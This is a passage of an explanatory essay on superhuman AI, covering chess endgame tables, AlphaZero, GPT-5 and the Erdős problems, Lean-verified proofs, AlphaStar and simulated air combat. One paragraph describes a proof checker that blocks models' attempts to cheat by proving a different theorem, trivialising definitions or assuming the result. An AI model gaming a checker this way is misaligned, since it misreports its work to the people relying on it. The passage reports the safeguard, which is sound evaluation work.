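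Larger tables contain much longer wins. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found one that took 243 moves, and the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. The seven-piece tables that a Moscow team completed in 2012 include a forced mate in 549 moves, and Bourzutschky has since found a win of 584 moves with eight pieces. For hundreds of moves, a grandmaster can recognise no progress. Griffiths argues that a player with unlimited computation does not need subgoals, so there may be no plan to find. In tournaments, the 50-move rule turns these wins into draws.

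### The human window

Michie thought that people in charge of more important systems could find themselves in Berliner and Day's position. He and Johnston place programs on a scale from tables, which need a great deal of memory but hardly any processing, to programs that search millions of possible futures, which need a great deal of processing but little memory. The "human window" is the narrow range in between, where a program's memory and processing are both comparable to a person's, so people can follow its reasoning. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person makes about 18 mental distinctions per second during intellectual work and stores at most 10¹⁰ bits by the age of 50.

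A program outside the window can give people too little explanation or too much. A table contains only the answer, while a search program can print every line it examined, which is too much for anyone to read. Michie and Johnston compare this excess to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where alarms and printouts overwhelmed the operators and caused them to make more mistakes. The equations used in weather forecasting also fall outside the window.

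An odd move in a chess ending does no harm, but if an air traffic system suddenly diverted flights from the American east coast to Dallas, its supervisors would have to decide whether it had spotted a danger or broken down. The bare instruction wouldn't help them. Michie and Johnston worried most about an air defence system that reported incoming missiles. American forces received three false warnings of a Soviet attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. The first came when an operator loaded a training tape by mistake, the second when a single chip failed, and the third apparently from an attempt to reproduce the second. Michie and Johnston wanted designers to build such systems around concepts that people already use, even if the systems performed somewhat less well.

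They also predicted that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable if designers carried on as before. That did not happen, and people now rely on many programs that nobody can follow in detail. One reason is that people can often check an answer without understanding where it came from. Endgame tables are an extreme example, because a second program can test every entry against the entries one move away. Nobody can check a missile warning like this in the few minutes available, so Michie's argument is much stronger for warning systems than for chess.

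van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, apply Michie's idea to a philosophical dispute. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and Searle argues that this isn't understanding. Van Emden and Vellino think an equivalent argument works for a test limited to one chess ending, where someone really could play by looking up moves. They look at how much memory and time different methods of playing need, and suggest that a program inside the human window would be a better candidate for thinking as people do.

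### What a booklet leaves out

The Rubik's cube shows how much memory people save by accepting a worse solution. In 2010, a team that included the programmer Tomas Rokicki proved by computer that every position can be solved in at most 20 moves. They divided the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions into 2.2 billion groups, used symmetry and overlaps to reduce these to 56 million, and found a solution of 20 moves or fewer for every position in them. This took about 35 years of processor time, spread over many machines. They didn't keep a table of the solutions. At a third of a bit per position, as in chess, such a table would fill 1.8 million terabytes, about 100,000 times as much as the seven-piece chess tables.

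Suppose a fast human solver, who needs around 50 moves, has memorised 300 sequences of ten moves each. Every move turns one of six faces by one of three amounts, a choice among 18, which takes about 4.2 bits:

300 × 10 × 4.2 ≈ 12,600 bits

That is less than two kilobytes, not counting the patterns she uses to choose a sequence. By making 30 extra moves, she reduces what she has to remember by a factor of about a million billion. Each sequence also has a purpose, such as swapping two corners without disturbing the rest.

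### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Superhuman play can contain ideas that people can learn. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and chooses moves by combining a neural network with search. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They looked only for superhuman ability that comes from new knowledge or new ways of using old knowledge, rather than from sheer computing power.

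The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the list of numbers inside the network at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ the list at the same point in a rejected one, they looked for a list v such that:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

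The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many lists satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose one with as few large entries as possible. Where AlphaZero avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers tested whether each direction could be taught by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the idea and checking whether it then chose AlphaZero's move in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activity from human games could describe them as well as activity from AlphaZero's games could, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original directions.

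Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the best few dozen players in the world. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
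| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated when the pawn advanced. The pawn's advance weakened the squares around Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later, which justified the apparently wasted move. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing the solution called the detour "clever" and could explain what it achieved. The same player's score on puzzles involving that idea rose from none of four to two of four.

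The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle, and the second set may have been easier than the first. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice, so a strong player who had studied a dozen surprising solutions might have improved simply by expecting surprising moves. The researchers trained networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, but no grandmaster studied such positions, so the study can't separate learning a particular idea from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

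People have also learned from endgame tables, but they had to supply the ideas themselves. Rubery discusses a queen-against-rook position in which Black uses the rook to keep the white king from crossing a row, which the grandmaster John Nunn calls a third-rank defence. Knowing the name and purpose of this defence helps a player in many positions, whereas each table entry covers only one.

### No use outside the table

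A complete table doesn't help with even slightly different problems. The Independent gives the example of a pawn at the edge of the board and a bishop that can't control the square where the pawn would become a queen, which together can't beat a lone king that reaches the corner. A person who knows this soon realises that adding a second pawn on the same file and a second bishop on the same colour changes nothing. A computer without this larger ending in its table would capture a knight to reach it, because it evaluated the extra material as winning, and end up with a draw.

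That ending has six pieces, so modern tables cover it. The person's reasoning works for any number of such bishops and pawns, but a program relying on tables would need a far larger table for each extra piece. A rule change also requires new tables. Tables that ignore the 50-move rule list wins that don't count in a tournament, so builders had to recalculate them to include the rule.

Retrograde analysis also works for other games. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer combined a table of 39 trillion draughts endings with search to prove that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. But the method requires exact rules, a manageable number of positions and players who can see the whole board, and wars and markets meet none of these conditions. Even in chess, the strongest programs gain only a few rating points from endgame tables, because they already play most of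 the endings well without them.

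## GPT-5 and the Erdős problems: recall mistaken for discovery

Someone who plays a chess ending from a table knows that the moves came from the table. The source of a language model's answer is much harder to identify, because the model has learned from a large part of the published literature and may also be able to search the web. Even its developers may not know whether it worked out the answer to a hard question or found it in an old paper. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive publicly mistook solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 had found in existing papers for new ones.

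The questions came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them in some 1,500 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Scientific American, another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, typed one of the problems listed as open into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a paper that solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more.

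Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He later deleted the post, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* preserves it along with Bloom's reply, which called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom wrote that GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to him, that already solved the problems.

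### What "open" meant

Sawhney and Sellke give their own account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. They explain that in practice "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Weil's post took the label to mean that nobody had solved the problem.

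Finding the papers was still useful. A mathematician who settles one of Erdős's questions without knowing that he asked it has no reason to mention him. Google's Gemini later found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089. A keyword search is little help when a paper uses different terms, but a language model can often recognise the same statement in other words. Over the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly by finding existing literature, which saves people from trying to prove what is already known. GPT-5's advantage here was how much it could search and read, and mathematicians could use that advantage through ChatGPT.

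### Weights, context and search

A language model can get a published result from its weights, from its context window or from a search tool.

A language model stores each fact across many weights. In 2023 the computer scientist Mor Geva and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about a named person or thing. The early layers add associated information to the list of numbers that represents the name, and later layers copy the piece needed to complete the sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word.

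In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much the weights can hold. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Their models were small, but if the figure carries over to the network with 12 billion weights that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens, it gives:

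capacity: 12 × 10⁹ weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁰ bits

text: 10¹³ tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit ≈ 4 × 10¹³ bits

Such a network can store about a thousandth of its training text, even at Shannon's low estimate of one bit of information per character. Training favours what recurs in many texts, so a remark that appears once, in a paper from 1981, is likely to be lost. This makes search very important for finding forgotten proofs.

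A model that has lost the details can still write something that looks right. In 2025 the psychologist Jake Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 references did not exist. It invented about 6 per cent of the references on major depression and nearly 30 per cent of those on two less-studied disorders. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted. Sawhney and Sellke faced the same risk, but a reader can detect an invented reference by trying to open the paper.

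Text in the context window is available word for word, but models use it less reliably as the window fills. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text. The sentence shared no keywords with the question, so a model asked which character had been to Dresden had to infer the answer from a mention that someone lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts and 70 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens.

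Google's results on inputs of up to a million tokens suggest that newer models do better, but engineers still work around the problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Pharos, a system Liu and his colleagues built to run GPT-6 Astra on a single problem for many hours. It keeps its plans and proven results in files outside the context window, and each part of the system reads only the instructions for its own approach. Three mathematicians had failed to get a new proof of a known geometry theorem from GPT-6 Astra Pro, even with many hints. Pharos found one unaided in 20 hours, after accumulating 273 intermediate results, of which the final proof used four. Pharos also checks its own work and probably did far more computing, so the extra memory can't be the only reason it succeeded.

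### False alarms and new proofs

Mathematicians keep a public record, started by Terence Tao, of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the record's entries up to the end of June 2026. In at least 57 cases, a model worked with little human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In at least 24 others, somebody later found such work, though not always the same proof. So about three in ten of the results that at first looked new and largely unaided turned out to have a precedent, and the share may grow as people keep looking.

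On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. A model's solution to problem 397 led to a similar disappointment around the same time. Liu recounts that the problem had already appeared in a Chinese selection test for the 2012 mathematical olympiad.

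Barreto and Price succeeded in January with problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Tao judged that the AI had solved it more or less autonomously and knew of no earlier proof, although people had proved similar results by similar methods. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. A model's failure on an open problem may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the model's ability.

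In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model did something much harder by disproving one of Erdős's conjectures. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a plane. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives almost 2n. Cleverer arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than n. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human paper like it to a top journal "without any hesitation". Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

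Some impressive results lie between recall and invention. In August OpenAI announced ten more, including the first known group (a kind of algebraic structure) that cannot be approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traced the key step to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019, and complained that OpenAI had announced the result as if there had been no recent progress. Even so, Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Both papers had been available for years, but nobody else had combined their ideas in this way.

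### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Announcements like these don't show the success rate. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies report successes but not failures, and often omit the number and cost of their attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to supply the missing figures. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the problems still open in August 2026, choosing ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

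In the test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which would take a person 54 years to read at one an hour without a break. A solution counted only if it was a proof or disproof that a computer could check.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the whole run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets for further attempts, which brought the total to five solutions at a cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each.

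| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the largest of n whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part almost manages with two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
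| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can the number of links grow in networks that avoid a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Astra solved two problems reliably and a few with luck, but has not yet solved most of them.

Astra's repeated successes are also some evidence against recall. Its four proofs of problem 126 use three different arguments, which give bounds of different strengths. If it had memorised a forgotten paper, it would more likely have produced the same argument every time.

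### The proof of problem 548

One of the five proofs is short enough to follow in outline. A network is a set of n points, some joined in pairs by links, and a tree is a connected network without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points.

A network made of separate groups of k − 1 points, with every pair in each group linked, shows why the number can't be lower. Each point has k − 2 links and each link joins two points, so the network has exactly (k − 2)n/2 links. It contains no tree with k points, because no group is big enough. With nine points and k = 4, the network is three separate triangles with nine links in total. The conjecture implies that any network of nine points and ten links contains every four-point tree.

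Astra's proof takes all n! orderings of the network's n points and counts, in each ordering, how many points are linked to the first one. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and a link is counted whenever either of its two endpoints comes first. If the network has m links, the total count is therefore 2m(n − 1)!.

The proof then limits the same total in another way. An argument that proceeds from smaller trees to larger ones shows that if the network does not contain a particular tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Putting the two together:

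2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than this must therefore contain the tree, as Erdős and Sós conjectured.

Counting one quantity in two ways is a standard technique, and so is arguing from smaller cases to larger ones. Mathematicians had used such tools for decades and had proved many special cases, but there was no known full proof for Astra to recall. The new part was choosing a quantity that made both counts work. That choice seems to count as an idea, even though the techniques were familiar. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious and warn that experts may need a long time to separate significant new ideas from repackaged old ones.

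### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Epoch could score these proofs without waiting for experts to read them because Astra wrote them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A long proof, like a long sum, can fail at any step, and Lean checks proofs as exactly as a calculator does sums. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules, so a proof can't skip steps with phrases like "clearly" or "by a similar argument".

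Epoch's checker also rejects a model's attempts to cheat by proving a slightly different theorem, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an extra axiom. It runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again on a separate system. Lean could still contain a bug, but Epoch expects false proofs to get through only very rarely.

Translating a proof into Lean is expensive. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it, so Epoch's scores may well understate what the models can do.

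Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. For some sets this share never approaches a single value, so mathematicians distinguish the highest value it keeps coming close to from the lowest. An AI agent disproved the conjecture on one reading of "density" and proved it on a second, while a third reading is still open. Each proof was valid, but someone had to decide which question Erdős was asking. Mathematicians had a similar dispute in September 2026 over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Critics questioned whether the opening statement of the Lean version, which has about 230,000 lines, faithfully expresses the original problem.

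People may also learn little from a checked proof. Tao expects that there may soon be verified proofs of major results that no human understands well enough to explain. In November 2026, according to Liu, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as a short note and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second.

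### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem and the results are correct, the success rate is about 9 per cent.

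Many of the results remain unchecked: Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release. A single wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI corrected fourteen more and said that its own audit had found the problems. Lean would have caught the wrong sign, but the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

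Outside experts have only begun to check the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and thought seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program he helped develop, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived after corrections. This suggests that the model's results may be better than its proofs, though the evidence comes from the program's developers and covers only a few papers.

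Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

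### Telling recall from discovery

A search that finds no earlier proof can't settle whether a solution is new, because "open" on Bloom's site in 2025 meant only that such a search had failed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) therefore treats the 50 solutions to open problems it surveys as claims, not as a final count.

Problems with unpublished solutions make a better test. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute questions they have answered in their own research but whose solutions have never appeared online. Tao reports that in the second round, which tested models available in May 2026, for seven of the ten problems at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof. The models could not have memorised those proofs, although they could have combined published methods to reach them.

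Outsiders with access to a model can also run it several times and compare its arguments, as Epoch did, but OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts or the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt, until others can repeat the result.

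Someone who only needs the answer doesn't need to know whether the model recalled or discovered it, because an old proof is as valid as a new one. The distinction matters for predicting how a model will do on questions that nobody has answered, because success at finding old papers is poor evidence of that ability.

The difference between recall and discovery also affects who benefits. Anyone with a good search tool can recover a published result, so recall gives a lasting lead only over people who lack the tool. A discovery or a new combination of published ideas belongs to whoever has it until they publish it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company did not name them, and it withheld the proofs until October. In pure mathematics, a few weeks' lead brought it little more than credit and publicity.

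## AlphaStar and simulated air combat: winning by precise control

In a battle, a good decision achieves little if it comes too late or the shot misses, so a program may beat experts through fast, exact control as well as through better judgement. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat two professionals at the video game StarCraft II. In August 2020 a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Observers disagreed about whether control or judgement had decided these contests.

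### Strategy and control in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually between two players, that lasts about ten minutes. Each player starts with a base and a dozen workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send out scouts to learn what their opponent is planning.

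Players call planning the economy and research "macro", and controlling individual units "micro". *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the cloak, and then switch it on and off at the right moments. A player who skips any of these steps ends up worse off than if they had not tried.

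Micro, the control of individual units, can decide a fight between equal armies. Suppose each side has two units, and each unit does 10 points of damage per second and dies after taking 100. The first side aims both units at one enemy, which dies after five seconds, and then at the other, which dies five seconds later. The second side spreads its fire evenly and loses both units, while the first side's two units survive with 25 points left each. The sides differed only in how they chose targets, and a real fight may offer dozens of chances at once to gain an advantage this way.

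A StarCraft player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), and professionals average more than 300. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that some earlier programs carried out tens of thousands of actions per minute, yet none had beaten even a strong casual player.

### Ten wins against professionals

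AlphaStar is a neural network that first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against many versions of itself. The versions that played against the professionals had each trained on up to 200 years of game time in 14 days.

A human player sees one part of the map at a time, moves the view around and clicks on units with a mouse. AlphaStar instead received a list of all visible units, with each one's position, damage and abilities, and gave orders by specifying a unit and a coordinate. Unscouted parts of the map were hidden from it too, but it saw everything else at once, never used an action to move the view and never misclicked.

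On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, five games to none. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three races, though he specialises in another. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, by the same score.

*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, reported that the program beat MaNa and TLO while averaging 277 actions per minute (APM), fewer than MaNa's 390 or TLO's 678, with an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

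### Five seconds of combat

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270. Over their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached 615 APM and AlphaStar 495. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. Such a predictable burst carries very little information, so it is compatible with a human output of about 10 bits per second. AlphaStar peaked during the fight that probably won it the game, and most of its actions there moved a unit, picked a target or used a special ability.

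Korzekwa then measured bursts in 15 games between professionals. Outside combat the players often reached 550 to 600 APM, partly by holding down a key to repeat an order. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above about 450. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar peaked near or above 500 in combat in every game it won against MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds, without wasted clicks.

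The sample is small and depends on one person's judgement. Korzekwa, who says he is not an expert at the game, decided by eye which moments counted as combat. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds out, a large error for a five-second window. The gap is too wide for errors of either kind to erase. He concluded that speed had probably won the matches, but that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

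DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. Its main evidence was a new version that had to move a camera as a person does. After a week's training, this version was almost as strong as one that could see the whole map. However, DeepMind measured this in games between programs, and both versions could presumably act in the same fast bursts. The comparison is therefore some evidence that AlphaStar did not depend on seeing the whole map, but it is no evidence about whether it depended on fast clicking.

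### A camera and a speed limit

On 24 January 2019 MaNa beat the camera version in a live broadcast. He noticed that it mismanaged its units when he harassed it in a particular way, and he exploited this.

The camera version had had only one week of training, half as much as the versions that beat MaNa in December, so its loss doesn't show that AlphaStar's view of the map had been decisive. In DeepMind's own league, versions with that amount of training had lost 94 per cent of their games against the December versions. MaNa had also had five games to learn how such programs play. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training both contributed to the loss, but couldn't rule out that every version had the same weakness and MaNa only found it in his sixth game. A better test of the camera's effect would have had MaNa play more than one game against a version with the full view and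 the same one week of training.

DeepMind set stricter limits for the final version after consulting professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard. Vinyals and colleagues list them:

- The program had to use a camera, and some details of enemy units outside its view were hidden.
- It could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds.
- About 110 milliseconds passed between an event and its earliest possible response.
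- It had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so an unexpected attack could catch it between looks.

Twenty-two actions in five seconds sounds much slower than the bursts of December, but the units differ. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a separate post about the final version from that October, explains that one of the program's actions can include selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three. The cap therefore allows:

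22 × 3 × 12 = 792 APM

In practice the program stayed well below this. Korzekwa looked at replays from players who believed they had played against it online, and found peaks of no more than 380, none of them in combat. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that there were also limits over longer periods, to keep the average reasonable.

DeepMind let the final version play anonymously on the European server against people who had agreed to take part. It won 61 of 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, and its ratings put it above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players. It now played all three races and was rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

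The game's rating system turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the players' ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player wins with probability:

P ≈ Φ((r₁ − r₂)/568)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below x. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his recent games. Against him, AlphaStar's Protoss player would win with probability Φ(−59/568), or about 46 per cent, and its Zerg player about 19 per cent of the time. These are rough predictions from 30 games per race, and TLO was handicapped in December by playing an unfamiliar race. Even so, the restricted AlphaStar was roughly a match for a good professional when it played Protoss, its best race, and clearly weaker when it played Zerg, its worst. That is a remarkable level for a program with a camera and a speed limit, and it is hard to explain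 without a good deal of competent strategy.

The new limits did not clearly restrict AlphaStar to what a person could do. Vinyals and colleagues report that its peak rates were well below those of its opponents. Playing Protoss, for example, it never exceeded 587 effective actions per minute, while the fastest human burst was 1,814. This comparison has the same problem as the one in January, because people reach their highest rates outside combat. AlphaStar could also select any group of units directly, whereas a person has to assign them to keys beforehand. Players who studied the replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

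TLO thought the games felt fair. He noticed that the program, like a human player, now missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, so he is well informed but not independent.

### Changing only the action limit

Changing only the speed is a better way to find out what it contributes. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits, using one map, one race and a shortened training run, and gave each a rating based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of other programs. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's strongest standard opponent scores 603. The last column uses the paper's formula, 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), where d is the rating difference.

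| Limit, compared with the final version | Actions in five seconds | Rating | Estimated chance of beating the version with the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving AlphaStar's action limit made almost no difference to its strength. Even at a tenth of the normal limit, or about 26 actions a minute, it was far stronger than the standard opponent. So acting often contributed little to the final version's strength.

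The bottom two rows surprised the researchers, since a player who may act more often can always choose not to. These results suggest that the faster versions spent their training on refining fights and learned fewer strategies. If that is right, the experiment measures how speed affects learning as well as how much speed helps in a game. It doesn't show that AlphaStar's bursts were useless against MaNa. DeepMind could have tested whether they helped by removing the limit from a fully trained version and having it play professionals, or by slowing the game to a tenth of its normal speed so that people had time to control each unit properly.

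Another experiment in the same paper removed what the program had learned from people. A version trained without any human games was rated 149, below the game's "very easy" opponent at 418, although it had the same precise control as the other versions. A version that only imitated people, without further practice, was rated 936. Precise control was evidently of very little use without a plan, and AlphaStar's plans came largely from human players, at least at first.

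Limiting AlphaStar to a camera view hurt its play more than halving its speed did. Versions that only imitated people beat the strongest standard opponent in 96 per cent of games with the full view and 87 per cent with the camera, so the camera roughly tripled their losses.

None of these tests limited how accurately AlphaStar carried out each action. A version limited to 11 actions in five seconds still gave its orders to exactly the units it selected, so the tests isolate the effect of the number of actions but can't separate precise control from good decisions. There is no obvious setting that would separate them fairly. Choi points out that chess without a clock becomes a problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond for thinking leaves hardly any room to plan. Any choice of interface makes a slightly different game, and Vinyals and colleagues admit that nobody agrees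 on which is fair.

A high ranking is also weak evidence that a program can cope with opponents who study it. AlphaStar played its human opponents anonymously, and usually only once each. Tuomas Sandholm, who develops poker programs, told Gizmodo that it probably had exploitable weaknesses, and suggested letting a group of people practise against it for tens of thousands of games. In Go, researchers later trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person, and the program found a way to win by slowly encircling a group of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games with it.

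### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials with eight teams to see whether programs could learn close air combat. At the final event in August 2020, Heron Systems' program beat Lockheed Martin's for first place. It then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Both sides flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns, and the program won all five fights.

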